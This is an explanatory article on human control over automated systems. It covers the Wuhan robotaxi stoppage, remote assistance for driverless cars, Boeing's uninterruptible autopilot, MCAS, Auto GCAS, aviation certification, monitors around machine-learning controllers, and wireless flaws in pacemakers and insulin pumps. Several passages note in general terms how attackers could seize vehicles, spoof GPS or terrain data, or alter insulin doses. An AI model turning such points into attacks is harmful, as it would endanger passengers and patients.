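Police said nobody was hurt, but 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article marking 100 days since the stoppage, says that several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. Both accounts can be true because rear-end collisions often injure nobody. Still, with cars stopped on fast roads at night, the outcome could have been much worse.

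The share of the fleet that stopped is unclear. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while Hong Kong outlet 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts it at about 400. One hundred stopped cars would be about a tenth of the fleet on the first figure and a quarter on the second. Knowing why the other cars kept going could help explain the failure, but Baidu has not given a reason.

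### What caused it

The police made a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said they were still investigating. Apollo Go's customer service told passengers it was a network problem. Unnamed industry insiders cited by the news outlet The Paper thought an unexpected event had probably triggered a safety self-check that stopped the cars by design. 凤凰网's article says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and followed a rule to stop where they were, but it gives no source for this.

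These explanations are compatible, since a lost connection could have triggered the self-check, which could then have stopped the cars. But 金融科技日报 reported that, as of 5 September, Baidu had still not published the cause or described what it had changed. Outsiders cannot tell from what the company and the authorities have made public whether the trouble began with a software bug, a bad update, a failed server or an intrusion. None of the accounts contains evidence of an attack.

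If the connection failed by accident, nobody overrode the cars in the sense used here, but the passengers were in much the same position as if somebody had. An intruder able to cut that connection could presumably cause the same stoppage deliberately.

### China's freeze on new permits

In April, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other agencies called in officials from cities with driverless taxis or trials and told local governments to review safety. China also stopped issuing new permits for autonomous driving, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities. Baidu also had to suspend its Wuhan service, while rivals Pony AI and WeRide said they were operating normally elsewhere.

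Regulators finished their review in late June and resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a July report that again cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In early July, Wuhan residents began posting videos of Apollo Go cars back on the road, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could order rides in three districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A month later the service still ran mainly in the suburbs, and users in Caidian district waited a long time without getting a car.

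A draft national standard completed on 16 June may matter more than the freeze did. 凤凰网 reports that it would require a car's onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote help. If a lost connection did stop the Wuhan cars, this is the right requirement, since it would give each car its own fallback.

### San Francisco's power cut

Waymo had a smaller stoppage in December 2025, when a substation fault cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. The Next Web explains that Waymo's software treats a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars could in principle handle a dark intersection, but they sent the company's remote staff so many requests for confirmation at once that the staff could not keep up. Dozens of cars stopped and blocked streets as a result. Waymo suspended the service and later updated the software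 so that the cars would cross such intersections more decisively.

Requests for help can pile up quickly. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, 70 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks one question an hour, which produces 50 requests a minute. If a power cut makes 500 of the cars each ask a question every two minutes, those cars alone produce 250 requests a minute, and the queue grows by more than 100 each minute. This can happen even when every car is working as designed, because they all depend on the same staff.

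The Next Web argues that remote staff make the difference between "inconvenience and entrapment", because Waymo has them while Baidu's Apollo Go fleet was fully driverless. The San Francisco stoppage fits that argument poorly, since Waymo's cars stopped while waiting for those staff. Apollo Go also had staff meant to answer passengers' calls and go out to the cars, and they were overwhelmed too.

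The city's trouble with driverless taxis continued after the software update. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Waymo cars stalled, ran out of charge and needed towing in a series of incidents that included gridlock on 4 July 2026. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin, with San Francisco's mayor beside him, proposed federal standards to keep driverless taxis from blocking emergency crews or driving through active crime scenes.

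### What remote staff can tell a car to do

Waymo compares remote assistance to phoning a friend. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a question to a staff member, who looks at the scene and answers. Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson describing these as mostly "multiple-choice questions". The staff do not steer, brake or accelerate, and the software keeps driving while it waits. Waymo says its software can reject the answer.

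In February 2026 Senator Ed Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about this work. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) on the day of the Wuhan stoppage. All seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it wrong information. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a car's ability to reject bad advice cannot be the only protection against it.

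Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour. An intruder or a dishonest employee could do more with that control than with a list of answers the car can reject.

Waymo has about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The US staff include a team that handles collisions, towing and contact with the police. The workers in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it trains them in US traffic rules and checks their criminal and driving records.

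Markey worries about the distance between Waymo's cars and its overseas staff. Messages take 250 milliseconds to travel one way between them, compared with 150 for its US staff. A car going 30 miles per hour covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 2 metres in 150. In his report, Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but he acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote advice. The delay should matter little when a stopped car requests guidance on whether it may cross a dark intersection. It matters more when someone is driving remotely, and Tesla gave Markey no delay figures.

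He has also warned that hostile actors might find it easier to seize an overseas centre physically, according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). That may be true, but someone could attack a centre in Michigan over the network from anywhere. Wherever the centre is, the damage depends on what its staff can make a car do and how many cars they can reach. The link that lets staff help a stuck car also gives an attacker a starting point, as the Jeep's mobile connection did.

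None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars need help, a figure relevant to both safety and how autonomous the cars are. Without it, outsiders cannot judge how many staff a company would need in a power cut, or what its cars would do if the remote assistance centre went offline. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and says he is drafting legislation. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices.

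### When stopping is not safe

Human drivers usually fail one at a time. Ice or a dead traffic light affects everyone on the road, but each driver responds separately, and some will find a way through. Cars with the same software are likely to respond the same way, so if one waits for an answer that never comes, the others nearby probably will too. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, told the BBC that the events in Wuhan showed the cars could "still go wrong in completely new ways", even if they are safer on average.

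The companies' main fallback is a minimal risk condition, a state in which a car that can't carry on does as little harm as possible. Several told Markey that a car out of contact with its remote staff would typically pull off to the side of the road. Stopping in the lane is easier to engineer, because the car doesn't need to find a route or a gap in traffic. This may be safe enough at walking pace in a quiet street, but on a fast road the stopped car becomes an obstacle with the passenger inside. A hundred cars stopping in their lanes at once can also block the police and recovery crews on their way to help.

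In Wuhan the doors opened, so in theory every passenger could get out. Mr Lu's car eventually pulled over by itself, which suggests that, at least by then, it was physically able to stop somewhere better than the middle of the road. Even at the roadside he stayed in his seat, because he was on an elevated road and did not know which way to walk.

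## Who should be able to take control of an aircraft

A driverless taxi that loses its instructions can stop, even if it stops in a bad place. An airliner has to keep flying until it is landed, and until recently that was the pilots' job. After hijackers flew airliners into buildings on 11 September 2001, Boeing proposed an autopilot that would fly the aircraft to a landing and that nobody on board could switch off. The company first applied for a US patent on this "uninterruptible autopilot" in February 2003, according to the European version of the patent, and received it in 2006.

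### An autopilot without an off switch

The Canadian version, *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, starts from the weaknesses of locked doors and armed guards. A bulletproof cockpit door keeps hijackers out, but a pilot may open it if they threaten to kill a passenger. A guard may hold back for the same reason, or several attackers may overpower him. Threats work because someone on board can still give in. Boeing's inventors therefore wanted to remove "any type of human decision process" that the situation on board could influence.

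A pilot could engage the system, onboard equipment could engage it automatically when the controls seem to be at risk, or someone on the ground could engage it by radio. The system then disconnects the cockpit controls and draws power from a separate supply, with circuit breakers that the people on board can't reach. It needs this supply because a crew can normally stop a faulty electrical system by cutting its power. The autopilot then lands the aircraft, following commands stored on board or sent from the ground.

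A hijacker who knew that the pilots could no longer do what he wanted would have no reason to threaten them. But an outsider who managed to send a valid trigger would take control away from the crew, who could not regain it. An intruder in the ground network might do this to many aircraft, whereas a hijacker has to board them one at a time.

A government could also use the link. In 2021 Belarus used a false bomb warning to divert a Ryanair flight to Minsk, then arrested a journalist on board. The authorities had to deceive the captain, who could in principle have flown on. With control of an uninterruptible autopilot, they would not have needed his cooperation.

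If the landing commands were stored on board, people on the ground could start the system but not steer the aircraft, and an intruder could at worst force a landing at an airport chosen in advance. But stored commands can go out of date, for instance when an airport closes a runway or a storm moves in, and somebody would then need a way to change them.

No airline is publicly known to have installed the system. Conspiracy theorists have blamed it for the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in 2014, without evidence that the aircraft had it. Concerns about safety, including hacking, have kept it out of service. Patent rights probably no longer prevent its use, since Google Patents lists the Canadian patent as expired. Automatic landing is not the obstacle either, since airliners can already land themselves in fog once the crew has chosen the runway and lowered the wheels. Garmin's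 Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can land some light aircraft after a passenger presses a button, although a pilot can switch it off.

An airline might refuse the system even if it trusted the radio link, because the system could engage by mistake. Suppose the world's airlines make 35 million flights a year and the system engages by mistake on one in a million. The pilots on 35 flights a year would then be unable to intervene. If one in 50 of those flights crashed, the system would cause seven crashes a decade, so it would have to prevent more than seven to be worth having. These figures are invented, but the problem remains with more favourable ones, because the system would be on every flight and very few flights are hijacked.

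Boeing later patented a less drastic idea. *Automated safe flight vehicle* (Jones, Wenberg and Whelan, 2013) describes an aircraft that can take off, cruise and land without a pilot's input, and that lets a pilot leave the planned route only within limits. The crew would keep some control, but it would be harder to fly the aircraft into a building. Someone would still have to set the limits, and an emergency might require a pilot to exceed them.

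### The locked door on Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. His co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain asked to be let in and then hammered on the door. About ten minutes after the descent began, the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Manufacturers strengthened cockpit doors after the 2001 attacks. On the A320, crew outside could enter an emergency code if the pilots had passed out, but a pilot inside could use a switch to refuse entry, in case hijackers forced the code out of a flight attendant. The designers assumed that the dangerous person would be in the cabin. Boeing's inventors had worried that a pilot might open the door when he shouldn't, but at Germanwings the dangerous person was the pilot, who refused to open it.

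Whether an uninterruptible autopilot would have saved the flight depends on who could trigger it. The co-pilot would not have pressed a button in the cockpit. A button in the cabin might have worked, but passengers could have reached it too. A sensor that responded to blows on the cockpit door would have registered the captain's hammering, but a drunk passenger could also set it off by kicking the door.

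A command from the ground looks more promising, but controllers may not know when to send one. French controllers saw the aircraft descending without permission and got no answer when they called. Ten minutes is long enough to send a command, but they didn't know what was happening in the cockpit. A crew whose cabin has lost pressure will also descend quickly, and may be too busy to answer the radio. Controllers who took over every aircraft that behaved like this would sometimes take it from pilots who were doing the right thing. If the French controllers had waited until they were sure, they might have run out of time over the Alps.

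The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose a simpler remedy at first. Within days of the crash, it recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, and in 2016 it let them drop the practice if they had assessed the risk. A flight attendant in the cockpit can open the door for the captain. The practice adds no new route for an attack over a network and wouldn't take control of a working aircraft away from a sane crew. However, it puts another person in the cockpit whom the airline has to vet, and it wouldn't stop a pilot determined to overpower a colleague.

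### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Germanwings crash is a reason to allow control to be taken away from a pilot, but pilots also sometimes need to take control back from an automated system, as in the two 737 MAX crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

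Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too steep, the software moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. The pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS started again about five seconds after they released the switch. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Lion Air's crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

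Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moves the tail. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same trouble in the same aircraft, cut the power, and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots also cut the power, but they were flying too fast to turn the tail's manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

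The uninterruptible autopilot would have deliberately put that power switch out of the crew's reach. If a sensor had failed, an aircraft built to the 2003 design might have flown into the sea with three capable pilots unable to stop it. A better design would compare several sensors, and the FAA required something similar when it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, and it acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

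Even when a crew is free to take over, it has to know whether the autopilot is on. In February 1991, the captain of an Interflug Airbus A310 approaching Moscow pushed the control column forward, thinking this would disconnect the autopilot. The autopilot stayed on and moved the tail to raise the nose. The crew also didn't notice when the autopilot eventually disconnected itself. The aircraft stalled four times in about six minutes before the pilots regained control, and all 109 people on board survived.

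### A system that takes control for a few seconds

Fighter pilots have accepted an automatic takeover that works very differently from Boeing's proposal. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio from another aircraft for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

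The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery at that moment, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It starts the recovery only when the path no longer clears the ground by a margin, and ends it as soon as the aircraft is safe.

When the system should step in depends on the pilot as well as the ground. Engineers define "time available" as the time left until even an immediate recovery would just scrape the terrain. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled out when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers decided from these dives that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds available would not annoy an alert pilot, because he would already have pulled up himself. In the student's dive, at more than 900 feet per second, the aircraft covered roughly 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

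Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm to the pilot or aircraft and not interfering with the mission. A pilot can therefore interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. The system also stays inactive during landings and refuelling, and when it detects a failure in equipment it depends on.

| System | What sets it off | Can the crew stop it? | When the crew regains control |
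|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterruptible autopilot | The crew, onboard equipment or the ground | No | Not during the flight |
| MCAS before 2019 | A reading from one sensor | Yes, by cutting power to the tail motor | After each push, though it could start again |
| Auto GCAS | A predicted collision with the ground | Yes | When the aircraft is clear of the terrain |

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. An earlier count by the US Air Force's research laboratory, AFRL, listed 11 pilots and ten aircraft, with the latest rescue in July 2020. Both counts come from the system's developers and leave out crashes it failed to prevent. But when a pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving at the ground, it would almost certainly crash without the system. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had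 accounted for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

Other military services seem convinced that Auto GCAS is worth installing. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit it to Israeli jets. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

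Pilots were much less keen at the start. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from an air-safety society, describes "fierce resistance" from them, although the system could save their lives. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn it off was an important reason pilots came to trust it, but this does not show how large the effect was. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots, whose main source of trust was the system's record of avoiding false alarms. They also valued its reliability, a familiar manoeuvre, and two arrows on the display that converge as a takeover approaches. The off switch is not among the four factors the study describes.

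The two findings are compatible if the off switch pushed the designers to build a better system. One pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving it unable to save anyone. The designers therefore had to make unnecessary pull-ups extremely rare. A badly designed uninterruptible autopilot would stay on even if pilots hated it.

But a system that pilots can turn off doesn't protect people from a pilot who intends to crash. If the Germanwings A320 had carried a version of Auto GCAS suited to airliners, the co-pilot could have disabled it before starting his descent. Designers could remove the off switch to prevent this, but pilots accept the system partly because they can turn it off.

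An attacker might also interfere with Auto GCAS by falsifying its GPS data or its terrain database, both of which AFRL says it relies on. The system checks its inputs for faults, so that a failed navigation unit, for example, cannot make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. These checks catch implausible data, so a careful attacker would make the false data plausible. The fallback is then the pilot, who can interrupt the recovery if he is awake and realises that something is wrong.

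### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Regulators require that a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board, be "extremely improbable", or expected no more than about once per billion flight hours. For passenger jets, they also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The number came from the accident record. When regulators worked it out, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

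10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour.

This is ten times stricter than the target for random hardware faults at the highest integrity level for cars. The limits for less serious failures are looser, at about one in ten million hours for "hazardous" failures and one in 100,000 hours for "major" ones.

The safeguards a system must have depend on how the company rates its failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it within seconds, so it rated the failure below catastrophic. That rating legally allowed the system to depend on a single sensor. But the assumption was wrong for pilots who faced several alarms at once and had never heard of MCAS. Studying the sensor's failure rate would not have exposed the mistake, because the assumption was about how pilots would react.

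Software poses another difficulty. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks by testing many valves, but could the same method show that a flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours? A billion hours is

1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114,000 years

of continuous running on one unit. Even that would not be enough. A program that fails exactly once per billion hours on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a billion hours without failing, so passing the test would be weak evidence. For 95 per cent confidence the program needs about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A company could run 1,000 copies at once and finish in 342 years. If it corrected a fault along the way, it would strictly have to start again, because the corrected program is a different one.

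Ten thousand copies running for a year would log 87.6 million hours. If none failed, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 3.4 in 100 million hours. That would be an excellent result, but this upper bound is still 34 times the rate the standard permits.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described this problem in 1993 and concluded that nobody could measure software reliability at this level. They also rejected the idea of having several teams each write the program, with the versions serving as backups for one another. As with the taxi's three braking channels, backups help much less if they share faults, and programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately, and the versions failed on the same inputs far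 more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how often such versions fail together would require the same impossibly long tests.

These sums cover only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks.

### Judging how the software was made

Since regulators cannot demand a measured failure rate for software, they look at how the company wrote it. The main standard, DO-178C, sets five levels according to the harm a failure could do. The number of objectives ranges from zero for software whose failure would not affect safety to 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic, which is Level A. At Level A, the company must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and someone other than the developer must verify the work for 30 of the objectives.

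One Level A test shows how strict this gets. Suppose the software should pull up only if the ground is close and at least one of two altitude sensors is healthy. There are three conditions, each true or false, so there are eight combinations. The testers must show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the others stay the same. Four well-chosen cases are enough here:

| Ground close | Sensor 1 healthy | Sensor 2 healthy | Pull up? |
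|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the distance to the ground, the first and third only in sensor 1, and the last two only in sensor 2. If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the sensors, the first row would show the mistake.

This method is good at finding code that doesn't do what the requirements say. It cannot guarantee a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and DO-178C doesn't assign such a number to any of its levels. It also can't make up for a bad requirement. MCAS broadly did what Boeing had specified when it moved the tail in response to one sensor. Airliners' good safety record suggests that the overall approach works, but that record comes from conventional software with trained pilots on board who could usually step in.

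### Certifying against attackers

DO-326A covers deliberate electronic attacks ("intentional unauthorised electronic interaction"), which its companion standard, DO-178C, does not address. The company identifies the systems an attacker could reach, from the maintenance laptop to the passengers' wireless network, and works out what would happen if the attacker altered or blocked their data. It rates the harm on the same scale as accidental failures, so an attack that could bring down the aircraft counts as catastrophic. The company then has to show that its protection is strong enough. As with cars, it grades the likelihood of an attack instead of giving a rate per hour.

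For years the FAA imposed security requirements one aircraft type at a time, through "special conditions" attached to each approval. In August 2024 it proposed adding them to its general rules for large aircraft, engines and propellers. EASA had already added a standing requirement for large aircraft in 2020. Its wider rules on information security, which also cover organisations such as airlines, took full effect in February 2026.

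An uninterruptible autopilot would make it hard to say who counts as "unauthorised", because, like the driverless taxi, it would accept commands from anyone who holds the key, or from a government that can give orders to the key-holder. The designers could make it reject any destination that isn't already stored on board, or require two separate organisations to approve each takeover.

### Rules for machine learning

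Learned software fits DO-178C badly. A neural network contains very few if-then decisions. It performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so one test image can run nearly every line of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will treat the next image. Its behavior depends on millions of learned numbers, and no engineer can trace one of them to a requirement.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend putting a simpler safety system around such a network. A monitor checks whether the aircraft can still reach safety, and a backup controller takes over if the aircraft is about to lose that ability. The network can then be as complicated as the designer likes, because the safety case depends mainly on the monitor and the backup. Auto GCAS uses this design with a human as the main controller. Engineers would not have to verify the monitor again each time they retrained the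 network, though Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers would still need some confidence in the network itself.

The arrangement depends on being able to state what is safe. Rules such as "do not hit the ground" and "keep a minimum distance from other aircraft" are easy to write as equations. It is much harder to define the right decision when an engine is on fire, the nearest runway is short and a passenger is having a heart attack.

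EASA has been working towards approving machine learning in stages. It sorts systems into three levels: those that assist a person, those that work in a team with one, and those that act largely by themselves. In its 2021 guidance, it divided the third level according to whether a human could override the system's decisions, and put systems that nobody could override at the top. In 2024 it extended its guidance from the first level to the second. It published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers the first two levels and leaves the third for later.

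A machine-learning autopilot that the crew could not switch off would therefore have no settled path to approval in Europe under that proposal. Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot needs no machine learning, so its makers could try the older path. They would have to show that a wrongful takeover ending in a crash is extremely improbable, without counting on the crew to correct it.

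## Pacemakers and insulin pumps with wireless links

Medical regulators have no equivalent of aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which applies equally to everyone on board. They accept some risk of pacemaker failure because the patient's own heart is more likely to fail, and a doctor can weigh the two risks for each patient. A wireless link complicates that decision because it helps the doctor treat the patient but can also give a stranger access to the device.

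### What the link does for the patient

A pacemaker is a small computer and battery implanted under the skin of the chest. It sends electrical pulses down wires into the heart when the heart beats too slowly. A similar device, the implantable defibrillator, can also stop a dangerously fast rhythm with a shock. The wireless link lets a doctor check the battery, read the recorded heart rhythms and change the settings without another operation. A bedside transmitter can send the same data from home, so the doctor may learn of a failing wire weeks before the next appointment.

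The evidence that home monitoring saves lives is mixed. IN-TIME, a trial published in 2014, followed 664 heart-failure patients with implanted defibrillators for a year. Ten patients died in the group with daily monitoring and 27 in the group without it. REM-HF, a British trial of 1,650 patients published in 2017, found no reduction in deaths or unplanned heart-related hospital stays. Its staff reviewed the data weekly, which may partly explain the difference.

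An insulin pump sits outside the body and delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin. People with type 1 diabetes need the insulin because their bodies make little or none. A wireless link can carry readings from a glucose sensor to the pump. In an automated system, a program uses those readings to set the dose every few minutes, so the treatment depends on the link.

Older devices often acted on any message in the right format, as a traditional car network does. Checking who sent a message uses power, which is scarce in an implant that has to run for years on one battery. An emergency doctor in another city may also need to access the device without a password.

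Jerome Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed in 2011 that he could turn off an insulin pump like his own from 100 feet away, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Prognosis for Medical Device Security*. Barnaby Jack of the security firm IOActive made a pump release all its insulin from 300 feet away. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told government auditors in 2012 that its reviews of medical devices covered accidental interference but not malicious attacks.

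### The 2017 pacemaker update

On 29 August 2017, the FDA announced a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. St. Jude Medical had made them, and Abbott had since bought the company. The FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017) explains that an intruder with commercially available equipment could change a pacemaker's commands, drain its battery or make it pace the heart wrongly. The agency knew of no patients harmed in this way. After the update, any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker would have to prove it was authorised.

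The company had dealt with a related flaw in its bedside transmitters that January by sending a patch over the network, and patients only had to keep the transmitter connected. To have the pacemaker itself updated, patients had to visit a clinic. The update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats per minute.

Any such update can go wrong, and the FDA published how often St. Jude had seen problems in earlier updates. The following numbers come from applying those rates to all 465,000 pacemakers.

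| Malfunction | Rate | Expected number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| The update is incomplete and the old software reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The device loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

The last figure is

465,000 × 0.00003 = 13.95.

Allowing for chance, the update could have disabled anywhere from about seven to 22 pacemakers. There were no known attacks on pacemakers, so the update would probably have disabled more of them than attacks had.

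That comparison makes the update look worse than it was. If a failed update and a successful attack did equal damage, the update would be worth having only if it prevented at least one attack for every 33,000 patients over the remaining life of their devices. But when an update fails, the patient is in a clinic with staff who know what has just happened, whereas an attack could come while the patient is asleep at home. The lack of known attacks before August 2017 was also a poor guide to the future, because the flaw was public by then. The update could well be worth having even if it prevented far fewer than 14 attacks, though nobody could say how many it would prevent.

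Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports about 406,000 updates worldwide over two years, to defibrillators as well as pacemakers. Complications followed about 130 of them (0.032 per cent), mostly discomfort from the backup pacing. About 16 patients (0.004 per cent) needed more surgery, and roughly one suffered a major harm such as fainting. These are the company's own figures, and their categories differ from those in the FDA notice, but they suggest that the warning about rare failures was realistic. Some of the operations resulted from an existing hardware fault in certain defibrillators, and Abbott expected new software in the doctors' programming equipment to halve the rate of surgery.

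Only about a quarter of Abbott's active devices had received the update by September 2019, although some of the others were newer and came with the software installed. The Jeep recall reached nearly every car in about the same amount of time.

### How doctors and patients were told to decide

The FDA and Abbott advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. Replacing one requires surgery, with a risk of infection far higher than 0.003 per cent. Instead, doctors were to discuss the update with patients at their next regular visit and decide together. The FDA asked doctors to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, the device's age and the patient's preference.

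If a patient's heart could not keep going without the device, doctors were to consider doing the update where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were available. They were also to save the settings beforehand, in case the update erased them, and check them afterwards.

This advice could reasonably lead to different decisions for different patients. A 90-year-old woman who depends completely on her pacemaker might decline the update if the device is due for replacement in six months. The update would protect her only until then, a failure would be an emergency, and the replacement will come with the new software anyway. A 45-year-old man whose new pacemaker steps in only occasionally might accept the update, because he has perhaps ten years of exposure ahead of him and would probably be fine if the device stopped for an hour.

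The risk from a wireless link also depends on whether someone wants to harm the patient. In 2007, when Dick Cheney was US vice-president, his cardiologist disabled the wireless function of his defibrillator in case an assassin tried to use it. Few patients face that threat, so the average risk across patients would have been a poor estimate of Cheney's.

Doctors had little training for such decisions. Stephanie Domas, a medical security engineer at the research institute Battelle, said in Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* that this was really the first time they had needed to decide whether to fix a cyber threat when the fix itself posed a safety risk. In *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?*, Zeitler and Kramer (2021) recommend discussing cybersecurity with patients before the operation and again at follow-up visits.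 They add that patients differ in how much they need or want to know.

*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, a 2019 viewpoint article, describes the software repair as much better than replacing the implants. It cites a study in which a quarter of patients had the update at their next visit, with no pacing failures. This is encouraging, but a study of several thousand people could easily miss a failure that disables one device in 33,000.

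### Insulin pumps that could not be repaired

In June 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to older Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps and make them deliver too much insulin or none (*Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, 2019). Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to unconsciousness and death. Too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. As with the pacemakers, the agency knew of no patient who had been harmed.

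Medtronic could not update these pumps, so it recalled them and offered patients different ones. About 4,000 US patients were using them, according to the American Hospital Association (2019). Replacing a pump requires a prescription and some retraining but no surgery, so replacement was much more reasonable than it would have been for a pacemaker.

The FDA told patients to keep the pump within their control while they waited, watch their glucose closely and cancel any dose they had not requested. Cancelling doses makes the patient the fallback, and it works only if she is awake and notices. The FDA also told patients not to share the pump's serial number. An attacker needed that number, so it served partly as a secret key even though it was printed on the pump's label.

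Medtronic had been recalling the pumps' old remote controls since August 2018. MedTech Dive (2019) reports that the FDA put that recall in Class I, its most serious category, in November 2019. Class I means that using the device may lead to serious injury or death, though there were still no reports of harm.

In September 2022 the FDA also warned about a newer line of pumps, the MiniMed 600 series, which includes the 670G, the first pump with automated dosing that the FDA approved. Someone nearby while a pump in the series was pairing with its other components might have been able to gain access and change the insulin delivery.

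### Why some patients wanted the flawed pumps

Months before the recall, some people with diabetes were searching eBay and Craigslist for these same pumps. Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019), republished from The Atlantic, describes how Doug Boss, an IT worker in Texas, met a stranger to buy some. Boss already had a newer pump under warranty, but he wanted the old model because he could hack it.

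By 2014 a few hackers had realised that the security flaw would let them control the pump's doses with their own program. Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand published such a program, OpenAPS, for free in 2015. By 2019 thousands of people were using OpenAPS or a similar system called Loop.

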